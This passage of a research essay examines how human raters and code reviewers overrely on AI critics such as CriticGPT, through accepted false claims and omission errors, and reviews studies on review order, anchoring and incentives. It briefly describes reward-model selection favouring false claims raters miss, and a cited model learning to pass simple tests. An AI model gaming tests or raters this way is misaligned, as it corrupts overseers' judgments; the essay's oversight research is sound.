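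On the separate scales, assisted contractors wrote much more comprehensive critiques than unassisted ones, but no more comprehensive than the critic's own. Unassisted contractors invented the fewest bugs, the critic invented considerably more, and assisted contractors fell in between; the order was the same for nitpicks. ChatGPT, prompted to act as a critic without the special training, invented more bugs than CriticGPT.

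McAleese and colleagues say unassisted contractors found less mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they had gaps in their knowledge and some of the inserted bugs were difficult. Writing more comments can make a critique more comprehensive, but it also creates more opportunities for error.

### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

The same trade-off appeared between models. Those that reported more nonexistent bugs also found more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any given problem, real or not. The researchers built a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets them adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic.

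The search forces the critic to quote a new piece of the code, so that it has to find something to comment on, and samples four different continuations. The critic's reward model scores all four. The search keeps the best two and forces each of them to continue with another quotation, again in four different ways. The first round produces four critiques and the next three rounds produce eight each, which makes 28. The method then picks the critique with the highest value of

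*reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages*.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. A length modifier of 0.1 adds 0.1 per comment, so the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the contractor gets the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the contractor gets the long one. Critiques chosen at the higher setting will catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. In the main experiments, CriticGPT used a middle setting that gave four quoted passages on average, so if the code has one serious bug, the contractor typically has about three other comments to judge.

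McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best training data. The best setting depends partly on how the ratings are used. When raters rank two answers to the same request, a false complaint about only the better answer can reverse the order, as can a missed bug in only the worse one. Errors that affect both answers equally leave the order unchanged.

The reward model is also a weak safeguard against convincing false claims. It predicts how contractors will rate a critique, so a false comment lowers the score only if contractors tend to recognise it as false. Selecting the highest-scoring of 28 critiques could therefore favour comments that are wrong in ways contractors don't notice. This is the same mechanism by which Wen, Zhong and colleagues' model learned to write programs that pass simple tests. The known bugs offer some protection, because during training contractors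 could see whether a critique had found the real problem, but they offer less against a critique that finds the real bug and adds an invented one.

### Did contractors defer to the critic?

Assisted contractors' critiques contained more invented bugs than unassisted contractors' did, and this difference is the closest available measure of accepted false claims. The assisted contractors started from the critic's comments and seldom added their own, so most of the invented bugs in their critiques presumably came from the critic, and the contractors didn't remove them.

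This doesn't show that they checked less carefully than they would have checked their own ideas. The form asked whether a critique had at least one invented bug, not how many, and a longer critique is more likely to have one even if each comment is equally reliable. In Saunders and colleagues' data, 27% of unassisted comments were invalid. At that rate, if errors were independent, a critique with one comment would have a 27% chance of containing something false, and a critique with two would have a 47% chance. Length alone could explain some of the rise on code. But whatever the cause, a rater who keeps a false comment has accepted it, and the sound code still gets a lower score.

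Contractors often deleted the critic's comments, which is strong evidence against blind deference. Keeping a comment unchanged and removing it were both common, while rewording one or adding a new one was less so. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the assisted contractors' critiques contained fewer spurious claims than the critic could achieve at any setting. Random deletion would not have produced this result, because it would have removed true and false comments alike. It would have left a shorter critique with fewer invented problems and fewer real ones, much like the critic's own output at a lower length setting. The contractors must therefore have been able to tell some of the false comments from the true ones.

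The study did not record which deletions were right, so it is unknown how well the contractors could tell false comments from real ones. A contractor who removed two invented bugs and one real minor one would improve the critique on most of the scales, and losing the real bug would barely affect the scores. It is also unclear how many of the remaining false comments the contractors checked and wrongly accepted, and how many they never checked.

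The judges also came from the same pool as the people they judged. A false claim about an unfamiliar library that convinced one contractor may well have convinced the next, in which case it was not counted as an invented bug. A judge may also have mistaken a correct but obscure comment for a fake. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims, and judges agreed less about the other qualities of a critique than about whether it mentioned the known bug. The description of that bug did not help them check other comments. Undercounting is probably the larger problem for studying overreliance, because the false claims most likely to fool a rater are also the most likely to be missing from the count.

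### How a false claim survives a check

One of the published samples contains a comment of this kind. A participant in Perry and colleagues' study had written encryption code that imports its cipher from a Python package called Crypto. CriticGPT made two substantive comments. One was that the code discards the authentication tag, a short value used to check whether anyone has tampered with the message. The other was that the preferred name for the library in use, PyCryptodome, is Cryptodome, and that the name Crypto risks a clash with PyCrypto, an outdated and insecure library.

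McAleese and colleagues write that at least one comment on this code is an invented bug, but they don't specify which. The comment about the tag is correct, since the decryption function never checks it. The comment about the name is probably the invented one. PyCryptodome deliberately installs under the name Crypto so that it can replace PyCrypto, and the name Cryptodome belongs to a separate edition of the library, so the import is normal. But PyCrypto does exist, is outdated, and uses the same name, and installing both libraries together causes problems. A rater who looks up the comment will find all of this confirmed, probably before learning which name belongs to which package.

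Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, observed people checking AI answers in this way. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct (75% were). They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Afterward they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, although confidence rose less for wrong answers. Several explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI, but a non-expert could easily miss such evidence in twenty minutes.

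Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference to accuracy, which averaged 73% with it and 74% without it. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The list was not a critique, and the experiment did not involve code, which a rater can often run. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people check unfamiliar claims than about whether critics work.

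Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could question a model answered more accurately than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they did not converse with the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. This suggests that some of the improvement came from participants simply answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

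The same policy would explain much of what the assisted contractors did. A contractor who knows how PyCryptodome works deletes the comment about its name, while one who doesn't keeps it because it sounds right and the critic has been right about other things. Across all contractors, this would produce frequent deletions, few additions, and a rate of invented bugs between the human's and the critic's. If this explanation is right, the false claims that contractors kept should mostly concern libraries and topics they did not know, but McAleese and colleagues do not break down the claims that way.

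It would also mean that programmers and raters overrely on AI for the same reason. In Perry and colleagues' study, participants without security experience copied more of the assistant's database code and may not have been able to tell that it was insecure, just as a rater may not be able to tell that a critic's complaint is unfounded. A more capable critic would make fewer false claims, but a larger share of them might concern things the rater doesn't know, and the policy doesn't protect against those.

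### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

More hopefully, judging a critic's comment may be easier than judging the code from scratch, because the comment points to a specific line and problem, which leaves the rater much less to check. Deciding whether to keep a comment is, in effect, critiquing a critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this more accurately than they critique answers.

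The 32 annotators, all graduates, answered multiple-choice exam questions in reading, mathematics and reasoning. At the first level they answered alone. At the second they saw two other people's answers and the reasoning behind them, and at the third they also saw two critiques of those answers. Accuracy rose with each level on all five tasks. On the mathematics questions, for example, accuracy went from 66% to 83% to 91%, while the time per question stayed roughly the same.

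In these tests people had written the critiques. The versions in which an AI model wrote both the answers and the critiques are closer to a rater's situation. The researchers chose mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of the annotators, and used a smaller and a larger version of the Qwen2.5 model. The effect of the critiques is the difference between these two columns:

| Questions and model | Accuracy with two AI answers | Accuracy with two AI critiques as well |
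|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53% | 56% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 69% | 70% |
| English, smaller model | 59% | 67% |
| English, larger model | 67% | 64% |

Each test had 64 questions, so these differences amount to two, one and five more correct answers, and two fewer in the last row. People beat the AI's own accuracy at the previous level in most of the comparisons, but there is only weak evidence that AI critiques add much to what people get from the answers alone. On the mathematics questions with the smaller model, the annotators' average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 out of five, and they answered two more questions correctly.

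Wen, Lou and colleagues do not report how often annotators followed a wrong critique, so their results give no rate of accepted false claims. They do report something similar for AI judges. One model, Qwen2.5 14B, reached the right answer in only 1.1% of cases when both answers it was shown were wrong. People might do better, but the result is a reason for caution about using a second critic to confirm the first, since two critics trained in the same way could easily make the same false claim.

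False claims are also harder to detect in code than in these exams. Each exam question has one correct option, so when two critiques conflict, the annotator knows that at least one is wrong and where to look. Code can have any number of flaws, so a false comment about a library name does not contradict the true comment beside it, and a rater can accept both.

### Harsh verdicts and pre-filled forms

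People may also be more willing to accept an AI's verdict when it is harsh, which would make them especially likely to accept a critic's false complaints. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student's work, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own.

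When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if it was labelled as a colleague's, and by about 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the error was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

This supports the idea that people accept an AI's harsh errors more readily than a person's, but the effect is small, at 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Teachers' final marks were further off when the proposed mark was too lenient, by 1.8 to 1.9 points, whether they were told an AI or a person had proposed it. The label's effect on lenient marks was estimated imprecisely and could be as large as its effect on harsh ones, although a test that combined both cases found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

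The paper's explanation is less secure than its finding. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the harsh AI was competent. But they also report that teachers considered human graders more able than AI graders in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They asked about these beliefs only after the teachers had given their marks, and they describe the evidence as suggestive. The subgroup results don't give a clear prediction for programmers. The effect was significant among teachers confident with technology but not among those who taught science and technical subjects, and the authors advise caution in comparing the groups.

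Most of the teachers' error did not depend on the AI label. Even when they were told a colleague had proposed the 5, they were well over a point off on average, though they could work out the right mark from the list in front of them. The paper describes strong anchoring on the proposed mark, whatever its source. If raters behave similarly, they accept some false claims for reasons that have little to do with trust in AI, and a human colleague's draft critique would have much the same effect.

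The two OpenAI experiments had different defaults. Saunders and colleagues' labelers had to click on a comment about a summary to use it, whereas McAleese and colleagues' contractors, who reviewed code, found the comments already in the form and accepted any false claims they didn't remove. The contractors also had to do more work to justify deleting a comment than to keep it. These differences may partly explain why the share of valid comments held up on summaries while invented bugs became more frequent on code, although the tasks, critics and measures differed too.

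Some evidence from other tasks suggests that such choices matter. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Jain et al., 2025) found that showing people a model's output often did not help them answer questions of factual accuracy, and that how the model assisted them made a difference. For code, a direct test would give the same critic's comments to two groups of raters. One group's form would already contain every comment, while the other's would start empty, with a button beside each comment to add it. If the first group submitted more invented bugs, the default would be responsible for the difference, and changing the form would be an easier fix than training a better critic.

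## Overlooking what the AI review leaves out

A pre-filled form may also lead to omission errors, in which the rater overlooks a flaw that the critic left out. Studies of programming assistants are of little help here, because returning code does not imply that the assistant has reviewed it. Code review at software companies is a closer match, where a developer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the program and an AI system may already have commented on it.

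### Developers who started from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, put professional developers in almost the same position as a rater with a critic. Their 29 participants had programmed for an average of 11.4 years, and all but one were working as developers. They reviewed short Java or Python programs they had not written, such as a stopwatch, a maze generator and a to-do list.

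The researchers had inserted 48 issues into the 12 programs, none as obvious as a crash. Most (78% in Java and 64% in Python) were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code, overlong methods, or documentation that did not match the program. The rest were functional defects, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

The plan was for each participant to review three programs, one in each of these conditions:

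- no AI review;
- a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked for a "detailed code review" of the program;
- a complete review, in which the researchers described every inserted issue themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase the comments, and told participants that the review was automatic.

The comments were already in the participants' editor, attached to the relevant lines. Participants could keep, reword or delete them and add their own, much as the CriticGPT contractors could with their pre-filled forms. They could also run the program and its tests. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

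| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
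| Reviewers' confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review made the final reviews longer without increasing the share of inserted issues in them. Most of the extra material was minor. Two developers who had not taken part rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3, though their agreement was only fair. The average was 2.2 for the inserted issues, 1.8 for the other issues that unassisted reviewers found, and 1.6 for the other issues that GPT-4 raised. Reviews that started from GPT-4's took longer on average, but the difference was not significant and the medians (42 and 37 minutes) were closer together. Reviewers' confidence did not change significantly.

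### How equal totals can hide omission errors

GPT-4's review appears to have affected what reviewers noticed, even though they found half of the inserted issues with or without it. The review already contained 42% of the inserted issues on average, and reviewers kept most of its comments, so they must have found very few others themselves.

Suppose there are 100 issues, of which a reviewer working alone would find 50, and the AI review lists 42. If the reviewer would have found half of those 42 anyway, the AI adds 21 new ones, and the reviewer should finish with 71. A reviewer who finishes with 50 has missed 21 issues that they would have found alone. The total doesn't show these omission errors because the 21 new issues from the AI offset them.

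More generally, let *h* be the share of issues that the person finds alone, *a* the share that the AI names, *b* the share that is in both groups, and *L* the share lost to omission errors. If the reviewer keeps every correct comment, they finish with

*h + (a − b) − L*.

In the experiment this total was about equal to *h*, so *L* was about equal to *a − b*, the AI's new contribution. The trouble is that *b* is unknown. If GPT-4 named only issues that the reviewers would have found anyway, *b* is 42%, *L* is zero, and the AI review did neither good nor harm. If there was no overlap at all, reviewers lost 42 of the 50 points they would have scored alone. (These figures mix medians with means, so they are only approximate.)

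To measure *L*, one would compare how often reviewers with and without GPT-4's review found the inserted issues that it failed to mention. Tufano and colleagues report only totals, and with an average of two reviews per program in each condition, the comparison would be very rough anyway. They believe that the AI review biased the reviewers' search, mainly because of where the comments fell. Reviews typically covered about the same number of lines in every condition, but unassisted reviewers of the same program commented on different places, while assisted reviewers stayed close to the lines that the AI review pointed out. On the Java number converter, for instance, three unassisted reviewers together raised eight issues in places that neither of the others mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's review raised three such issues.

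Some of this clustering is automatic, because people who keep the same nine comments will overlap however thoroughly they read the rest of the program. Fewer distinct lines therefore does not prove that they read less of it. The clustering matters for training data whatever its cause, because it makes raters more likely to leave out the same problems.

The complete review provides some evidence against a general loss of attention. Reviewers given it reported 9.6 issues, 4.0 of them from the list, so they added about 5.6 of their own. Unassisted reviewers reported 7.7, of which roughly two would have been inserted issues, leaving about 5.7 others. So accepting a short list in full doesn't seem to have stopped reviewers from finding other issues. Reviewers given GPT-4's longer list added about 4.7, although the list presumably already included some issues they would have added. If there was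 a loss of attention, the length of the list may have contributed more than trust in the AI, because nine comments take a while to check.

The experiment is also too small to establish that the totals were equal. The paper's regression implies a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2 for the odds ratio. If half of unassisted reviewers find an issue, between a third and two thirds of reviewers with GPT-4's review might find it. The 71% in the example above is just outside that range, which is weak evidence against the idea that GPT-4 found a fairly random selection of issues and reviewers lost nothing. But the regression treats issues in the same review as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

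Tufano and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and call for replications. The programs were also small, at 75 to 528 lines, and the early-2024 version of GPT-4 is now several generations old. The participants responded to an email invitation, and the paper mentions no payment, so they were probably unpaid volunteers with little reason to search exhaustively. Most of the inserted issues concerned maintainability, so the result is weaker evidence about the bugs that would make a rater call an answer wrong.

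### Why the reviewers kept so many comments

On average, reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. (The means in the table, 7.1 out of 8.8, give 81%. The 89% presumably averages the percentages from each review, so short lists count as much as long ones.) The CriticGPT contractors, by contrast, often deleted comments. Both groups started with the comments in place and had to remove the ones they didn't want, so that default cannot explain the difference.

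The comments themselves may explain much of it. One of GPT-4's comments called a method's logic sound and suggested adding code comments to explain it, which left nothing to refute. CriticGPT's search method pushed it towards specific objections, some of them false, so the contractors may have had more to delete.

Keeping a weak comment also matters less in ordinary code review, where the programmer can ignore a minor suggestion, whereas the contractors' critiques went to judges who recorded nitpicks and invented problems. Contractors who worked with the critic regularly may also have learned what it tended to get wrong, while Tufano and colleagues' participants saw at most two AI reviews each. The two studies also used different counting rules, since an issue that a reviewer had reworded still counted as kept. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.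 Nobody checked whether the comments that reviewers kept were true either, so 89% is not a rate of accepted false claims.

The two groups look more alike in what they added. The CriticGPT contractors' critiques were no more comprehensive than the critic's own. They should have been more comprehensive if the contractors had added everything they would have found alone, unless the critic had already found all of it. So frequent deletion doesn't protect against omission errors, because a rater can check every comment on the form carefully and never look at the rest of the code.

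### When an earlier comment helps

An earlier reviewer's comments don't always narrow what the next reviewer looks for. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a code change and showed only some of them an existing comment about one bug. The change also contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type. The researchers expected the comment to make people better at finding the bug of the same type and worse at finding the other, because people tend to search for what is fresh in their memory.

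The comment made no detectable difference to whether developers found three of the four bugs tested. The exception was a missing check for a null value, an absent value that can crash a program. Developers don't normally look for this in a review, and those who had seen a comment about one missing check were much more likely to find another. They were not noticeably less likely to find the other type of bug. About 70% of the same developers showed the memory bias in question in a separate psychological test, so a bias that appears in a general test may not affect a code review.

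For raters this is a real benefit of a critic, since a comment about one unchecked file path could remind them to look for others. Omission errors may depend on whether a review looks complete. Nobody would take a single comment from a colleague as a sign that the rest of the code is fine, but a critique with four or more comments on different parts of the code could easily give that impression. However, Spadini and colleagues had only about twenty people in each of the two groups for each of their two code changes, so they could have missed a moderate loss. They also presented the comments as a human reviewer's, so the experiment can't show whether people are more likely to assume that an AI review is complete.

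### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Radiologists have a similar problem with software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and researchers have directly tested what happens when it misses something. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 practising film readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, either leaving the images unmarked or marking the wrong place. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers, and the researchers chose cases that would not make its worse performance obvious.

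The readers identified 52% of the cancers on average. To check whether this was so low because the cases were very hard, the researchers showed the same images to 19 other readers without the software's marks. The second group identified significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark. Both groups saw the same cases, so difficulty can't explain the gap, but differences between the groups might, since the researchers recruited the second group only after seeing the first result and could not assign readers at random.

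This experiment makes *L* in the formula above visible by keeping the software's contribution small. In the earlier trial, which had 50 readers and a more typical mixture of cases, gains and losses seem to have cancelled out. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, the standard analysis of that trial found no net effect of the software, but a later analysis by Alberdi's group found that it helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

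Later laboratory experiments had similar results. According to the summary in *The message matters*, people miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them than when there is no software at all. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark may draw the search to one area and away from others, so that the reader never sees the cancer, or that the reader may see it but decide it is harmless. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked something else, though the same laboratory has not found this consistently.

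A rater judging code might skip a function because the critic didn't comment on it. Or they might read the function, feel slightly uneasy about a line, and let it pass because they assume the critic would have mentioned any problem. Telling raters to read every function would help with the first problem but probably not with the second.

Mammograms differ from code in ways that limit the comparison. A mark on an image gives no reasons, while a critic's comment makes a claim that the rater can test, and the rater can run the program. How reassuring a missing mark or comment should be also depends on how common the problem is and how often the aid finds it. The mammography studies add evidence that trained professionals using an aid can miss problems they would have found alone. This is harder to establish in the code review experiment because nobody knows the overlap.

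### Judging first and seeing the AI review afterwards

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves and get the AI review only when they have finished. A rater following this advice would write and submit a critique, then see the critic's comments and revise. Anything the rater had already found would stay on record unless they deleted it.

Telling raters to look at the code before the AI review is probably not enough. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films in the normal way before consulting the software's output, but the readers still seem to have missed cancers because of that output. The readers did not have to commit to an answer before looking at the software's marks.

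Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a stricter version with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else, so its errors were partly omissions. Some participants saw the recommendation and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the recommendation.

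On questions where the AI was wrong, 49% of people working without AI picked the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those given an immediate recommendation and 27% of those given one of the three delaying designs. The delays helped a good deal, but people still did much worse than without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for making people stop and think than for making them answer first. The delays also did not improve overall accuracy, which includes questions where the AI was right.

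*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tests order more directly. After brief training, university students searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The computer marked the right place for 60 of the cancers, marked the wrong place for 20, and left 20 unmarked. Two experiments compared showing the marks immediately with showing them after a first answer. In one, participants who had given a first answer saw the marks only if they asked, and in the other they always saw them.

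Always showing the marks afterwards worked best. Participants missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared immediately, especially when the marks were wrong, and raised no more false alarms. Letting participants choose whether to see the marks worked less well. They asked for them on only 34% of the images and missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared immediately, although their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%. They were no more likely to ask when an image showed cancer, which suggests that people can't easily tell when they need help.

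Part of the benefit of answering first may have come from the extra look, because participants who did so saw each mammogram twice. A fair test with raters would give both groups the same total time. People who answer first may also search less carefully if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers covered less of an image on their first pass when they expected the software's marks than when they had no software. A company that had raters answer first could check for this problem by comparing their first drafts with critiques by raters who expected no critic.

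People may not like the order that works best. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who preferred and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, each review two of the company's real code changes. For one change, an AI assistant supplied a summary and possible concerns before the developer began, and for the other it gave no output until the developer asked it something. The researchers made the second version partly because of Tufano and colleagues' finding about highlighted lines.

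The developers mostly preferred to have the AI review at the start, particularly for large or unfamiliar changes. This makes sense because a summary is most useful to reviewers who don't know the code, but those reviewers are also less able to notice what it omits. The trial measured preferences, not the number of bugs found, so it can't show whether starting with the AI review made developers miss more bugs. The on-demand version also didn't require developers to judge the code before seeing the AI review, so it is closer to the optional marks in Kunar's first experiment than to the order that did best in the second.

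### Newer AI reviewers

These experiments used old or simulated models, and there is less evidence on how people review code alongside current AI reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written code changes, still lists controlled and field studies of reviewers' automation bias as future work.

The largest recent field study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it is to answer the question from records of ordinary work. It analysed 1.02 million reviewed code changes from 207 open-source projects, before and after the projects began to use AI reviewers. In many projects, decisions came faster when AI agents started the review or several agents took part. But most combinations of people and AI carried a higher risk of poor review quality than review by people alone.

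This does not establish that people check less when an AI has already commented, because Zhong and colleagues measured quality by warning signs that a simple rule can detect, not by the number of bugs found. One sign is a change of more than 500 lines, which describes the change rather than how anyone reviewed it. Another is that the same reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will trigger this rule even if its human reviewers work as before. Projects may also use AI agents more on large changes, which are harder to review in any case. The study therefore gives no estimate of omission errors.

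*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures on what AI reviewers miss. The test used bugs that people had found in real projects, and AI agents reviewed the code changes that introduced them. On open-source projects, the best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs among its five most serious comments, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. Agents did much worse on a company's private code, where they more often needed information about the project that the change did not show.

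A better AI reviewer contributes more and leaves less for the person to overlook. If it misses only bugs that the person would have missed without it, the person can't make any omission errors. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers have not reached that point. Their test included bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went into the program, and the best agent's top five comments missed about 20% of those. The agents worked alone, so it is unknown how many of the missed bugs a person using the agent's review would still have caught.

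## Pay, accountability and ownership of the code

A rater who reads only the critic's comments saves a lot of reading, and whether that is a bad choice for the rater depends on how a missed bug would affect them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance generally involves this kind of tradeoff. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the benefit of getting the answer right, mostly without noticing, and rely on the AI when checking doesn't seem worth it.

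They state this in words, but it can be simplified to an inequality. A person checks when

*q × d × s > c*

where *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *s* the person's stake (what they themselves lose if the error gets through), and *c* the effort of checking. Developers and raters can differ in all four. Pay, accountability and ownership mostly affect *s*.

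### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a suggestion from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, which made it about as accurate as people working alone. They measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

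One experiment varied the size of the maze. Without any explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 squares across) than on small ones (10 across). Half the participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. The line made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest ones (50 across). People who have the line can check whether it goes through a wall instead of searching for a route themselves, which saves a lot of work on a large maze.

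The form of the explanation also mattered. People who got a list of moves ("left, up, right") overrelied about as much as people who got no route at all. The list contains the same information as the line but is harder to check. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on the largest mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less at the higher rate. If the AI is wrong one time in five, someone who solves every maze correctly out-earns someone who accepts every suggestion by a fifth of a cent per maze at the low rate and ten cents at the high rate. Still, the estimated effect of the highlighted line in this experiment was more than two and a half times that of the fiftyfold raise. Making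 a check easier may therefore reduce overreliance more than paying people to check.

In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation along with the AI's suggestion. They gave up more for a highlighted line than for a list of moves, and more on medium mazes than on small ones, as the account predicts.

Like the highlighted line in the maze, a critic's comment leaves the rater less to search. Tracing the route through a maze settles the whole question, whereas checking a comment settles only whether that comment is correct. A specific comment makes it easier to confirm one bug or refute one false claim, but no easier to find a bug the critic didn't mention. On this account, better comments should lead raters to accept fewer false claims but do little about omission errors. A vague comment is more like the list of moves. A critic that attached a failing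 test to each complaint would come closer to the highlighted line, at least for bugs that a test can show.

The maze experiments used a low-stakes game with flawless explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not know how far their results extend to high-stakes decisions or to tasks without a single correct answer, such as many code reviews.

### Who pays for a missed bug

In a laboratory study, usually nobody has to deal with the consequences of flawed code. Perry and colleagues' participants received a gift card for their time, and no real system would ever depend on their code. Pride or a wish to please the researchers may have led them to check it, but a security hole would not have caused them problems later.

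At work, a developer who lets a bug through may later have to find it, fix it and explain it to colleagues. Developers can also pass this work on to others. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), which draws on the public writing of four well-known practitioners, quotes Simon Willison's complaint about junior engineers who send colleagues huge untested changes and expect code review to handle the rest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers inherit when AI-written code arrives without a rationale, proper validation or an owner.

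A rater's mistake harms the company and the model's users, and nobody could trace a bug in a future model's code to a particular rater's verdict. The rater loses something only if someone notices the mistake soon enough to act on it.

This makes laboratory studies of programmers a better guide to raters than one might expect. A participant who writes code for strangers and never sees it again has about as little at stake as a rater. These studies may exaggerate how careless developers are at work, where they have more to lose, but be about right for raters in this respect.

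### A second look at one task in seven

Companies can give raters a stake in their work by checking it. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT contractors who compared critiques had to explain their ratings in writing, and that a more experienced colleague reviewed a random selection of their tasks (14% for the median contractor). The paper gives no corresponding figure for writing critiques, the task in which contractors received pre-filled comments.

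If the second reviewer noticed half of a contractor's mistakes, 7% of mistakes would have consequences for the contractor. The penalty would then have to be about fourteen times as large to deter carelessness as well as it would if every mistake were caught. Losing a well-paid contract could easily be a penalty of that size. McAleese and colleagues do not say what happened to contractors after a bad review, so it is hard to judge how much they had at stake.

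Second reviews probably work better against accepted false claims than against omissions. The reviewer can test a claim that is written down, but to find an omission they have to search the code again, perhaps with the same critic's comments in view. Written rationales have a similar weakness. A contractor who kept a comment without checking it can paraphrase the comment as their reason for keeping it, and nobody has to write a rationale for a function they never thought about.

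Raters' decisions also depend on which mistakes reviewers object to. If reviewers mostly object to missed bugs, a sensible rater will keep every doubtful comment, because the only risk is deleting a true one. If reviewers mostly object to invented bugs, the rater will delete too many comments. The CriticGPT comparisons rightly covered both kinds of mistake.

### A bonus that rewards certainty

Another way to create a stake is to pay for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues did this with the students who judged programs without a critic. The students stated how confident they were in each verdict, and their pay depended on both the confidence and the verdict. If *p* is the chance that the verdict is right, the average pay per program is:

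| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8*p* | $5.00 | $6.60 | $8.20 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2*p* | $3.00 | $3.40 | $3.80 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty pays more than claiming 75% when 1 + 8*p* exceeds 2 + 2*p*, which is true for any *p* above 1/6. There are only two possible verdicts, so a student who picks the likelier one always has a *p* of at least 1/2. A student who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore always claim certainty, even when guessing.

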